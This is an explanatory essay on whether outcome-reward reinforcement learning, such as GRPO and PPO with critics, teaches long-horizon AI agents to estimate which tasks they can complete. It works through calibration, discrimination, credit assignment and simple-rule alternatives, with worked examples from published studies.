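# Whether reinforcement learning on long agentic tasks incidentally teaches AI agents what they can and cannot do

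## The question and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It reads a request, takes an action such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result, and continues until it submits an answer. Developers increasingly train agents by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. On long tasks, the reward often depends only on a check of the final result. It is an open question whether this training also teaches an agent which tasks it can complete, even though it isn't designed to.

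Suppose a coding agent has to repair a fault in a company's login service and can make up to 70 tool calls, each a command, a search or an edit. After 30 calls, its first repair still fails two tests. The agent can keep working on that repair, try another approach, such as reverting to an older version of a software library, or stop and report that it cannot fix the fault. The best choice depends on how likely this particular agent is to finish within the remaining 40 calls. A stronger model might be right to continue where a weaker one should stop, even if both have the same code, error messages and budget.

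To choose well, the agent needs capability self-knowledge, which is accurate information about which tasks it can complete, in a form it can use when choosing. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) explain in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* that attempting a long task uses money and time that could have gone elsewhere, so an agent has to know when not to act and revise its judgment as it works. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) likewise treats code repair as a decision problem that includes what to edit and when to stop.

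### How outcome reward trains an agent

The login repair is a long-horizon agentic task, meaning one that takes many dependent actions before anyone can judge the result. *Self-Credit* (2026) gives the usual formal picture: at each turn the model writes some reasoning, takes an action and receives an observation from its environment, and at the last turn it gives a final answer. The model's policy is its rule for choosing what to write next, given everything so far, and a rollout is one complete attempt under that policy. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is correct, for instance 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails. Both *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describe group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and its variants as the dominant training algorithms for agents. GRPO,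 which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, has the policy attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt against the others:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token, or fragment of text, that the model wrote during the attempt gets the same advantage. Training then makes those tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

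Suppose the login agent makes eight attempts and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing attempt about −0.58. Every step of a passing attempt gets the same +1.73, including any dead ends. A failing attempt gets −0.58 whether it honestly reported defeat or submitted broken code. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal. This matters on long software tasks because, according to *SPROUT* (2026), one minor error can invalidate a whole rollout and successful rollouts are scarce.

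A success estimate is the probability of success that an agent gives for a task before, during or after the attempt. No term in the formula contains this estimate. If this training improves an agent's estimates, it does so indirectly, because better judgments lead to actions that pass more tests.

### Two views of what the training produces

The incidental-training view holds that rewarding outcomes on long tasks also teaches agents what they can and cannot do, even though the reward isn't designed to. The reasoning is that an agent that misjudges its abilities wastes its budget on approaches it cannot finish, and so earns less reward.

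According to the heuristic view, an agent can earn the same reward without forming a self-model, by using simple rules about when to switch or stop based on cues in the task, such as the size of the codebase or a run of failed tests. A self-model is an internal representation of the agent's own abilities that is separate from its representation of the task and changes when those abilities change.

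No single author sets out the incidental-training view in full. Writers on AI risk have argued, mostly in passing, that an agent has to understand its abilities and limits in order to plan or to judge which jobs it can take on. Barkan and colleagues describe the losses from a bad attempt, and the papers on GRPO describe what the training rewards. It is an inference from these sources that training pushes agents toward self-knowledge, and none of these authors has established it. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues cautioned in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a model that seemed to predict its own success in their experiments might only have learned how hard questions are in general. The heuristic view extends this doubt to outcome reward on long tasks, which is also an inference.

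### Abilities that resemble capability self-knowledge

Several other abilities would help the login agent, and the literature does not always keep them apart from knowledge of one's own limits.

Task feasibility is whether anyone could complete a task with the available environment. If the fault is on a supplier's server that the agent cannot reach, no coding agent can repair it, and the agent can learn this from the network settings without knowing anything about itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) called an ability of this sort "self-knowledge". They collected 1,032 questions that have no definite answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 questions that a reader of Wikipedia could answer, then checked whether models expressed uncertainty about the unanswerable ones. GPT-4 scored 75.5% on the F1 measure, which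 combines the share of unanswerable questions a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. Two human volunteers averaged 84.9%. However, the scoring treats doubt about an answerable question as an error, and GPT-4 answered only 42.6% of those questions correctly. A model that admitted it didn't know the rest would have lost points for showing the same knowledge of its own limits that the login agent needs.

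Judging a finished answer is also different, because the evidence is in the answer. A good reviewer can find the flaw in a patch no matter who wrote it. Kadavath and colleagues observe that asking a model whether a proposed answer is correct is asking about the world, even when the model itself proposed the answer. Some decisions also have to be made before there is an answer to judge. The login agent has to choose a route while it has 40 calls left and no working patch, so it needs what Barkan and colleagues call in-advance confidence, rather than after-the-fact confidence.

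Situational awareness, in the wide sense, covers an agent's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. LessWrong's *Situational Awareness* gives Ajeya Cotra's definition, a cluster of skills that includes making predictions about oneself as distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the outside forces that shaped one, and understanding one's position relative to actors who have power over one. An agent could have much of this awareness, correctly giving its name, its maker and the purpose of its training, and still have no idea whether it can do the login repair. An agent could also conceivably estimate its odds accurately for every repair job without knowing which company built it.

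One part of situational awareness, self-location, does bear on the definition of capability self-knowledge. *Self-Awareness*, a proposal for a suite of tests, distinguishes it from self-knowledge and introspection. A model with self-location acts on what it learns about the model that has its name, rather than only answering questions about that model as if it were a different one. Suppose an agent has read that models with its name fail at database migrations and can repeat this when asked, but still takes on every migration. It does not have capability self-knowledge, because it does not use the information in its choices.

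### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

To see how the scores work, suppose an agent attempts ten repair jobs and completes five. Before starting, it gave itself a 90% chance of success on each of five jobs, and it completed four of those. It gave itself a 60% chance on each of the other five and completed one.

Overconfidence is the average success estimate minus the actual success rate. Here the average estimate is 75% and the success rate is 50%, so the agent is overconfident by 25 points. An agent is well calibrated if its estimates match its success rates at each level, so that tasks it rates 70% succeed about 70% of the time. This agent is poorly calibrated, since the tasks it rated 90% succeeded 80% of the time and the tasks it rated 60% succeeded only 20% of the time.

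Discrimination is how well the estimates separate the tasks the agent completes from those it fails, whatever the estimates' average level. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing would score 0.5 on average, and perfect separation scores 1. For example, five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. If the success had the higher estimate in 16 pairs, the estimates tied in eight, and the failure had the higher estimate in one, the AUROC is (16 + 4) ÷ 25, or 0.80.

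The table compares the agent's estimates with three alternatives for the same ten jobs. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the estimate and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Kadavath and colleagues use it because it combines calibration and discrimination. The last column gives the agent's net points if it takes only jobs it rated above 50%, gaining one point for each success and losing one for each failure.

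| Estimates (first five jobs / other five) | Overconfidence | Calibrated | AUROC | Brier score | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 25 points | no | 0.80 | 0.245 | 0 |
| 65% / 35% | 0 | no | 0.80 | 0.183 | 3 |
| 80% / 20% | 0 | yes | 0.80 | 0.160 | 3 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | yes | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |

An agent that gives every job a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated on this set, because half of the jobs succeed, but its estimates are useless for choosing among them. With time for only five jobs, it would have to pick at random and would complete two and a half on average, whereas any of the other sets of estimates would let it complete four. The agent that says 90% and 60% ranks the jobs as well as the 80%/20% agent does, but it takes all ten because it rates them all above 50%, and it ends with nothing.

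The top two rows differ by a flat cut of 25 points, which removes the overconfidence but adds no information about which jobs will fail. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, use this distinction to examine a prompt that makes agents look for bugs before giving an estimate. The prompt improves discrimination if it lowers estimates more for failures than for successes, whereas an equal drop only makes the agent less confident overall. The same check applies to reinforcement learning, because a drop in overconfidence after training could also be a flat cut.

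A high AUROC does not show that an agent knows its own abilities, because an agent that knew only how hard each job is for coding agents in general might rank these ten jobs just as well.

### From knowing an answer to completing a task

The measurement goes back to Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2022 defined P(IK), for "I know", as the probability that a model assigns to answering a given question correctly, before it has proposed any answer. To obtain the true value, they sampled 30 answers to each question and took the fraction that were correct. They then added a small output layer to the model and trained the whole network to predict these results. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, made well-calibrated predictions on trivia questions it had not seen in training, with an AUROC of 0.864. After training on trivia alone, its predictions still discriminated well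 on arithmetic (0.928) but much less well on school mathematics problems (0.624) and story completion (0.606), and they were often poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

P(IK) also depended on the information in the prompt. When the 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%. An agent needs estimates that change like this, because its chances of success change as it reads files and runs tests. But the article makes the question easier for any reader, so the rise isn't evidence that the model was using information about itself.

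The paper directly tests whether P(IK) reflects only a question's general difficulty, using two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different pretraining data. It compares their estimates on trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the questions only A got right and 0.408 to those only B got right. Model B gave 0.477 to its own and 0.409 to A's. If the estimates reflected only general difficulty, these gaps of about six points should not have appeared in both directions.

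A second test, in which each model was trained to predict the other's record as well as its own, gave a weaker result. On A's record, both models reached an AUROC of 0.863. On B's record, B reached 0.872 and A reached 0.846. So some of the information was specific to the model, but a different model trained on the same record could predict it almost as well.

These results show that a language model can learn to predict its own success when taught to, but they are mainly of historical interest as evidence about today's agents. The models answered single questions without tools, and they learned to make these predictions from explicit labels, which outcome reward on long tasks does not provide.

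Kaddour and colleagues extended the idea from answering questions to completing tasks. Their P(IS), for "I succeed", is the probability that an agent built on a given model completes a task, given the information available at the time of the estimate. That information is the task description and the code before the attempt, the partial record of the work during it, and the proposed patch afterwards. A separate agent built on the same model makes the estimate, so P(IS) measures what a model can tell about agents built on it, and the estimate can be based entirely on the difficulty of the task. Barkan and colleagues instead asked the working agent itself to estimate its chance of success after every tool call, within a budget of 70 calls. Both groups found the agents of their time overconfident.

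Training already produces the true value that such an estimate should match. When rewards are 1 or 0, the group average in GRPO is the fraction of the policy's own attempts at a task that succeeded, which is also how Kadavath and colleagues computed the true value of P(IK). The algorithm uses that average only as a baseline for scoring and never gives it to the model as a prediction target. Outcome reward can therefore teach an agent about its own success rate only through the effect of the agent's choices on the result.

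## Finding where outcome reward pays an agent to know its limits

One illustration from the literature on AI risk is a robot butler that lives with a family and does whatever jobs they give it. It has to know where its body is to avoid knocking over the plants, and it has to understand its own capabilities to judge accurately which jobs it can do. The argument is that developers who set out to build a good butler, or a good assistant that works on a computer, will give it this knowledge by default, because it could not do the job well otherwise. Coding is a harder case, since a patch can be correct even if the agent that wrote it knows little about itself.

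In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans, an AI alignment researcher, similarly says that an agent that doesn't understand its capabilities and limitations will find it very hard to make complicated plans. This is plausible, because a plan that includes a step the agent can't do, such as a database migration, will fail at that step. But Evans offers the claim as a reason to measure situational awareness and cites no experiment for it. The test suite he describes covers such things as whether models know their release date and can tell their own writing from a human's, but it doesn't test whether agents that know their limits plan better.

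Both arguments are about what a capable agent would need. Outcome reward will produce good self-assessment only if agents that assess themselves better earn more reward and training can detect the difference.

### Attempting or declining a whole task

Suppose an agent can either attempt a task or decline it. It gains 1 for a success, loses k for a failure and gets 0 for declining. If its chance of success is p, an attempt earns on average

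p − k(1 − p)

This is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k), so the agent earns the most reward by attempting only tasks where p is above that threshold. If the penalty for failure equals the reward for success, the threshold is 50%. If failure has no penalty, the threshold is zero, and the agent should attempt every task it has any chance of completing.

Now suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. If it cannot tell the two kinds of task apart, each task appears to have a 50% chance of success, so it has to attempt all of them or none.

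| Cost of a failure (k) | Attempt if p is above | Reward per task, cannot tell tasks apart | Reward per task, can tell them apart | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At k = 1, an agent that can tell the easy tasks from the hard ones attempts only the easy ones, earning an average of 0.8 on each and 0.4 per task overall. At k = 0, telling them apart adds no reward, because the agent should attempt the hard tasks anyway. It also adds none at k = 9, where even the easy tasks average zero reward and the agent does just as well by declining everything.

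Ordinary outcome reward corresponds to the top row, because a failed attempt and an honest refusal both score 0. In practice it discourages refusals. Suppose GRPO collects eight rollouts on one of the hard tasks, with one lucky success, five failures and two refusals. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others about −0.38, so the update makes refusing less likely, even though the agent fails at this kind of task nine times in ten. Ordinary outcome reward doesn't penalize failure or reward declining, as some experiments do.

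Barkan and colleagues point out that a doomed attempt wastes time and money. This applies to a deployed agent with a queue of jobs, but less to training, where each rollout normally has its own budget. If the agent spends all 70 calls on a hopeless repair, it still gets another 70 for the next task.

### Choosing between routes inside a long task

The incidental-training view therefore rests mainly on the choices an agent makes after it has started a task. Suppose an agent can do one part of a task in two ways, and it would succeed 90% of the time with one and 30% with the other. It succeeds 90% of the time if it knows which way works better for it, and 60% if it picks at random. If the task has five such parts and all of them must succeed, the agent that knows completes 0.9⁵, or 59%, of these tasks, while the agent that guesses completes 0.6⁵, or 8%. With ten parts, the figures are 35% and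 0.6%.

Although failure carries no penalty in this example, knowing which route will work multiplies the success rate by 1.5 in a task with one part, by nearly 8 with five parts and by almost 60 with ten. The example assumes that the agent can't recover from a wrong choice. A real agent can often notice its mistake and go back, which narrows the gap, but it can't recover the calls it has already used.

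The login agent has 40 of its 70 calls left and a repair that still fails two tests. It faces several choices of this kind, including when to abandon an approach. Suppose another 20 calls on the repair have a 10% chance of fixing the fault, while reverting the library has a 50% chance of working if the agent starts now and a 30% chance if it starts with only 20 calls left. Switching now is better, because trying the repair first gives a total chance of only 37% (10% plus 30% of the remaining 90%). A stronger model with a 70% chance of finishing the repair in those 20 calls would do better to continue.

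The agent also has to decide when to check its work, and the right choice depends on its own error rate. Suppose that running the full test suite uses up calls that would otherwise have added 3 percentage points to its chance of finishing, and that a check lets it fix half of its faulty patches. If 20% of its patches are wrong, checking adds 10 points and is worthwhile. If only 2% are wrong, checking adds 1 point, which is less than the 3 it gives up.

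Asking for help is another such choice, if the reward gives credit for it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a maintenance robot that can either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. Both count as success, so the robot should try the repair only if it is more likely to succeed at that than at finding an engineer. If the login agent has no one to ask, or if the robot scores 0 for reporting the fault, training gives that agent no reason to learn when to ask for help.

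In all these cases the best choice depends on the agent's abilities, so better self-assessment would earn more reward. But an agent might make many of the same choices by following cues in the task, which is how the heuristic view explains them.

### How the learning signal weakens with length

Training may fail to teach an ability even if it is worth a lot of reward. In the five-part example, an agent that guesses on every part succeeds 7.8% of the time. If it learns to choose correctly on one part and still guesses on the other four, it succeeds 11.7% of the time, a gain of about 4 percentage points. In a task with only that one part, the same improvement would add 30 points.

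The smaller gain is also harder to distinguish from luck. In the one-part task, attempts succeed 90% of the time on the right route and 30% on the wrong one. In the five-part task, where the agent guesses in the other four parts, these rates fall to 11.7% and 3.9%. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, detecting this difference with the same confidence would take about 28 times as many attempts. A GRPO group of eight attempts at the five-part task also has a 52% chance of containing no success, in which case the agent learns nothing from it.

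Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difficulty to sparse outcome rewards. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes two errors that occur when every step receives the final reward. Training can reinforce useless actions in successful attempts and suppress useful ones in failed attempts. Both errors affect self-assessment. If the login agent sensibly abandons a repair that can't work and then fails for some other reason, the update makes it less likely to abandon such repairs. If it persists with a bad approach and succeeds by luck, it becomes more likely to persist. These errors average out over enough attempts, since sensible decisions appear more often among the successes, but each attempt at a long task takes a lot of time and compute.

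*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) works out how many attempts this might take. In its simplified model, the strength of the training signal relative to its noise is proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate. If the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, the number of attempts needed for a useful update has to grow exponentially. If an AI model instead masters short tasks first and then moves up one step at a time, it always has a reasonable chance of success, and the number of attempts needed for each update grows only in proportion to task length.

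One experiment used chains of school mathematics problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem and the reward depends only on the last answer. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 3.6% of five-problem chains before training. It solved 1.5% after training only on chains of that length, and 9.8% after training that worked up from single problems to chains of five. The model gave single answers without tools, so the experiment is better evidence about the learning signal than about agents.

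Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, reach a milder conclusion. They prove that the ratio of noise to signal in training grows at most in proportion to the number of actions, as long as the signal does not shrink on longer tasks. In their tests on a simulated running robot, the ratio rose from 144 to 4,032 as the task grew from 5 actions to 200, a 28-fold increase for a task 40 times as long. The two results are compatible, because the exponential problem in Motwani and colleagues' model comes from a collapse in the success rate, and long tasks are much harder to learn from when the agent almost never completes them.

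The reward also carries little information. A pass or fail gives at most one bit, and only when the agent succeeds half the time. At the 7.8% success rate in the five-part example, it gives about 0.4 bits, which training has to use to improve all five choices. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model only a thousandth to a millionth as much information as an hour of training on predicting text. This limits how much a model could learn, but doesn't show which abilities it will lack.

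Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, had this problem when training a 122-billion-parameter agent on command-line tasks that could take more than 300 tool calls. Their first run with a pass-or-fail reward never beat the model they had already trained on worked examples. They then based the reward on how many of a task's checks the final result passed, and reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 49.4% to 64.0%. The successful run also used 15,000 carefully selected tasks and a second network to estimate progress, so the new reward may not explain the whole gain.

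Methods that assign credit to individual steps could help, but *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of these methods, notes that researchers have tested them only on attempts of 5 to 30 turns. It warns that on far longer tasks, estimates for each turn require a lot of compute and become statistically unreliable.

In at least one case, agents got worse during training at deciding when to answer, a decision that depends on self-assessment. *FOCUS* (2026) compares GRPO with two methods that give more precise credit to steps within an attempt, using a 9-billion-parameter model on three benchmarks. Late in training, the GRPO agents made far fewer tool calls on all three. They increasingly submitted an answer just after the system had condensed their working record to save space, even when they still needed to read the relevant statute or code. Agents trained with the other two methods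 kept making about as many calls as at the start. Outcome reward did not teach the GRPO agents when to stop. They may have misjudged whether they were ready to answer, or they may have learned a habit of submitting after the record was condensed.

However, the arithmetic changes if the agent learns one general skill instead of five separate choices. Suppose that better judgment raises its success rate on each part of the five-part task from 60% to 65%. Its overall success rate then rises by 3.8 points, compared with 5 points in a one-part task. If better judgment raises each part from 85% to 90%, overall success rises by 14.7 points, nearly three times the gain in a one-part task. A general improvement raises success equally in the five-part and one-part tasks when the agent succeeds at each part about 67% of the time, and above that level it raises success more in the five-part task.

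The incidental-training view is therefore more plausible for agents that are already fairly reliable, and for self-assessment that carries over from one choice to another. Motwani and colleagues' model rules out much of this carry-over because it gives each depth of the chain its own parameters. But an agent would earn the same larger reward with a good general rule of thumb as with a general ability to judge itself, so the calculation doesn't show which it would learn.

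### Forecasts of success in the training system

Some training methods do produce an explicit forecast of the agent's success. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, trains a second network, the critic, to learn a value function. The value of a state is the total future reward to expect if the agent continues from there with its current policy. When the only reward is 1 for a success at the end and there is no discount for delay, this is a probability:

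V(state) = probability that the current policy succeeds from that state

A value function is by definition a forecast of the agent's own success. After 30 calls on the login repair, the value might be 0.35 for one model and 0.80 for a stronger one in the same position. Task feasibility depends instead on what the best possible policy could achieve from that state.

The critic also learns from the kind of label needed to estimate success. Wei and colleagues trained theirs to minimize the squared difference between its forecast and the reward that followed. With a pass-or-fail reward and no discounting, this squared difference is the Brier score. The forecasts also help assign credit. If the forecast rises from 0.35 to 0.60 when the login agent reverts the library, that action can get credit for the 25-point rise, even if the attempt later fails.

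GRPO trains no critic and only compares whole attempts, so no part of the system has to predict whether the agent will succeed from its current state. Wei and colleagues say open-source developers largely abandoned critics after the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, because critics use more memory, complicate the software and often give unreliable estimates.

Longer tasks have revived interest in critics. Wei and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns. PPO, which uses a critic, beat GRPO, which doesn't, by up to 5.9 points when each update used 128 or 512 attempts. At 2,048 attempts, the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other. They ran each configuration only once, but the pattern matches their other experiments, in which a critic helped most when attempts were scarce.

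A good critic is still not evidence that the agent knows its limits, because in these systems the critic is a separate network that helps with training, and the agent acts without it. Wei and colleagues' critic also had access to each task's grading tests and target state, so its forecasts may have been accurate because of information the agent never had. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that raised the critic's forecast, but it doesn't train the agent to make that forecast. Yang and colleagues, whose 122-billion-parameter agent had a critic of the same size, report that a well-calibrated critic did not guarantee a better agent.

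An agent is more likely to be able to use a critic's forecast of success when choosing actions if the two share a network. *SAPO* (2026) represents the policy and the values of states and actions in a single model, so training teaches the agent's own network to forecast its success. Any resulting self-knowledge would not be an incidental effect of outcome reward, because developers would have given the network the forecast as a target. Anyone judging whether a training run might have produced self-knowledge should therefore ask whether it used a critic, what information the critic received, and whether the critic shared parameters with the agent.

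### What competence implies about an agent's internal models

Richens and colleagues approach the question from the other end. They start with an agent that is already good at goals of many steps and prove what its behaviour must contain. By a world model they mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities: the chance P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their agent can pursue goals of up to n steps, and its success rate on each is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. They prove that an outsider who sees only the agent's choices can recover every transition probability with an error of at most

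√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent reaches only a quarter of the best possible success rate on those goals, the error is at most 0.2.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that restarting a server works with some unknown probability. An outsider offers the agent two goals for the next 100 restarts, that at most k work or that more than k do, and the agent must commit to one with its first action. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 30, the restart works about 30% of the time. The agent's policy must contain this information for the agent to choose correctly.

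The result depends on long horizons. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals it must reach with its next action without encoding anything about the transition probabilities. In simulations with 20 states and five actions, they recovered fairly accurate world models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, which brings the theorem closer to language-model agents.

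However, these theorems concern the environment. An either-or choice shows which goal the best possible policy would be more likely to achieve. For a nearly optimal agent, knowing what is feasible is almost the same as knowing what it can do itself. The two differ for an agent that succeeds 35% of the time where a stronger one would succeed 80% of the time, and the theorems do not imply that such an agent knows its own success rate.

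One could try to extend the result by treating the agent's skills as part of its environment. The action would then be "attempt a patch", and the transition probability would be the chance that this agent's patch passes the tests. An agent that chose well over long sequences of such attempts would have to encode its own success rates in its choices. Richens and colleagues do not make this extension, and it would not show that the agent has a self-model. Their proof assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it cannot show that the agent's choices would change if its skills did. They also caution that the proof shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could encode its patches' 35% pass rate as just another property of the task, like the 30% chance that a restart works.

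## Checking whether task cues and simple rules would do as well

The heuristic view accepts that the best choice in a long task often depends on what the agent can do, but holds that something simpler than a self-model can lead the agent to that choice. For example, if an agent can treat its 35% pass rate as a property of the task, it may never need to represent itself.

### Substitutes for a self-model

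An agent may rely on general signs of difficulty instead of knowledge of its own abilities. A repair that touches twelve files in an obscure framework is harder than a one-line fix for any coding agent, and training can teach an agent to take more care with such jobs. These signs can be nearly as informative as self-knowledge. In Kadavath and colleagues' trivia experiment, one model learned to predict another model's record almost as well as that model predicted its own.

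An agent could also follow a fixed rule such as "after three failed tests, change approach". The right number depends on the agent, since a stronger one might do better to wait for a fifth failure. But training can find the number by trial and error. If attempts that switch after three failures pass more often than those that switch after one or six, the updates make the agent more likely to switch after three, and it doesn't have to represent why three works.

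Error messages and tests can make a forecast unnecessary, because the agent can try something and see whether it works. In the earlier five-part task, where one way of doing each part works 90% of the time and the other 30%, knowing the better way raised the success rate from 8% to 59%, because a wrong choice was final. If a test reveals each failure and the agent can then try the other way, it gets through each part with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.7, or 93%, whichever way it tries first. An agent that knows the better way and one that guesses would then both complete about 70% of tasks. At ten calls per try, working through five parts takes the agent that knows 55 calls on average, compared with 70 for the one that guesses. That difference matters if calls are tightly limited, but it is a much smaller advantage than before.

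When failure carries no penalty, an agent can also attempt every task, so it doesn't need to estimate its chances of success.

These substitutes work worst when a mistake does serious harm, can't be undone or goes unnoticed. An agent that deletes a production database can't learn from the error message in time to prevent the damage, and a patch that passes every visible test may still be wrong. In such cases the agent has to predict the outcome, though it might do so from general signs that a task is difficult.

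### How constant ability disappears into a threshold

A short derivation shows why a self-model may add nothing. Let x stand for everything the agent can observe about its task, including the code, the error messages and the remaining budget, and let θ stand for its ability. The probability that an action a leads to success is p(a; x, θ), and the agent earns the most reward by choosing

best action = the a that maximizes p(a; x, θ)

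If ability has the same value θ₀ on every training task, p(a; x, θ₀) varies only with a and x, so the best action depends only on x. A policy that maps observations directly to actions can then earn the maximum reward without a separate representation of θ₀.

For the choice between attempting and declining a task, ability turns into a cutoff. Suppose each task has a difficulty d that the agent can work out from x, and that its chance of success is

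p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

This formula is common in educational testing, and it gives a 50% chance of success when difficulty equals ability. If the penalty for failure equals the reward for success, the agent should attempt a task when p is above 50%, that is, when d is below θ. An agent of ability 2 should attempt every task with difficulty below 2. It can follow that rule without treating the 2 as a fact about itself, since 2 is also the difficulty beyond which attempts stopped being worthwhile in training.

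Simple rules can still do as well when an agent's ability is uneven. An agent may be good at Python and bad at database migrations, but it can see which kind of task it has, so it can use a lower cutoff for migrations than for Python. Similarly, if an agent reasons worse as its working record gets longer, it can learn to be more careful when the record is long.

A self-model increases reward only if ability varies in ways that x does not reveal. For instance, a developer might run some attempts on a compressed version of the model without telling the agent. Suppose that ability is 2 on half the attempts and 0 on the rest. A success earns 1 point and a failure loses 1.

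| Difficulty | Chance of success at ability 2 | Chance of success at ability 0 | Reward per task, ability unknown | Reward per task, ability known | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 95% | 73% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 38% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 27% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing its ability helps the agent only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, which the strong version should attempt and the weak version should decline. Both versions should attempt the easiest tasks and decline the hardest, so the knowledge makes no difference there.

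Even there, a simple rule is enough if the agent sees its results. Suppose the agent's ability is unknown but fixed, and it gets a series of tasks of difficulty 1. Its chance of success on the first is 50%. After one failure, the chance on the next falls to 39%, because the agent is now more likely to be the weak version, and after two failures it falls to 32%. By Bayes' rule, the chance depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. An agent that decides on each task separately can therefore keep a tally and stop once failures outnumber successes, and it will choose exactly as well as one that calculates the probability of each ability.

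### Why changing ability during training forces less than it seems to

But training is meant to change θ, so a cutoff that was right in the first week will be too cautious by the fourth. The agent may have to keep track of its ability after all.

However, the training that raises the agent's ability can also move its cutoff. Each update uses attempts by a recent version of the agent, so if harder tasks have become worth attempting, attempts at them earn more reward and become more likely, though the cutoff will lag a little behind ability. Suppose tasks are spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 4, with the same rewards as before, and ability rises from 1 to 3. If the cutoff stayed at 1, the agent would lose about 0.22 points per task by the end. If the cutoff trailed ability by 0.2, the agent would lose only 0.0025 points per task, because the tasks it wrongly rejected would have just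 a 50% to 55% chance of success.

A cutoff can rise as the agent improves only if the agent still attempts some tasks above it. If the agent declines them all, it gets no evidence from them that it has improved. Updates may also be too slow for kinds of task that rarely come up. Practice at debugging Python might make an agent better at debugging Go, but if it has learned a separate cutoff for Go, that cutoff won't change until more Go tasks arrive. An agent that used one estimate of its debugging ability for both languages would adjust at once.

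The agent's choices must therefore change as its ability changes. A shared representation of ability gives some advantage here when training covers many kinds of task and each is rare, but it isn't required. When training stops, θ stops changing, so the agent's latest cutoffs may fit the deployed version well.

### Different beliefs, same reward

The incidental-training view has a second gap. Even if an agent did estimate its own chances of success, training would not necessarily make those estimates accurate, because reward depends on what the agent does, and an agent can make good choices with bad estimates.

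Suppose the login agent should continue its repair whenever its chance of finishing is above 40%. One version of the agent estimates its chances accurately and continues when its estimate is above 40%. Another overestimates every chance by 25 points and continues when its estimate is above 65%. When the true chance is 50%, the accurate version estimates 50%, the inflated one estimates 75%, and both continue. When the true chance is 30%, they estimate 30% and 55%, and both stop. Because they always make the same choice, they earn the same reward, so training on outcome reward doesn't favor the accurate version.

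The inflation can be uneven. Any distortion that keeps the estimates in the same order leaves the agent's choices unchanged, provided the threshold shifts with it. The agent doesn't need a threshold to choose between two routes. It would pick the same route with estimates of 90% and 55% as with estimates of 50% and 15%.

Outcome reward can therefore improve discrimination, at least where a better ranking changes what the agent does, while calibration stays poor. An agent that reports a 90% chance of success before every job, but fails half of them, may still be choosing sensibly among its options. Whether training updates change an agent's estimates in practice is a separate, empirical question.

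Dominic Johnson and James Fowler gave an evolutionary version of the argument in *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011). In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both are harmed, and the stronger one wins. Each is unsure how strong the other is and claims the resource if it believes it is stronger. Natural selection in this model favours individuals that overestimate their own strength, as long as the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

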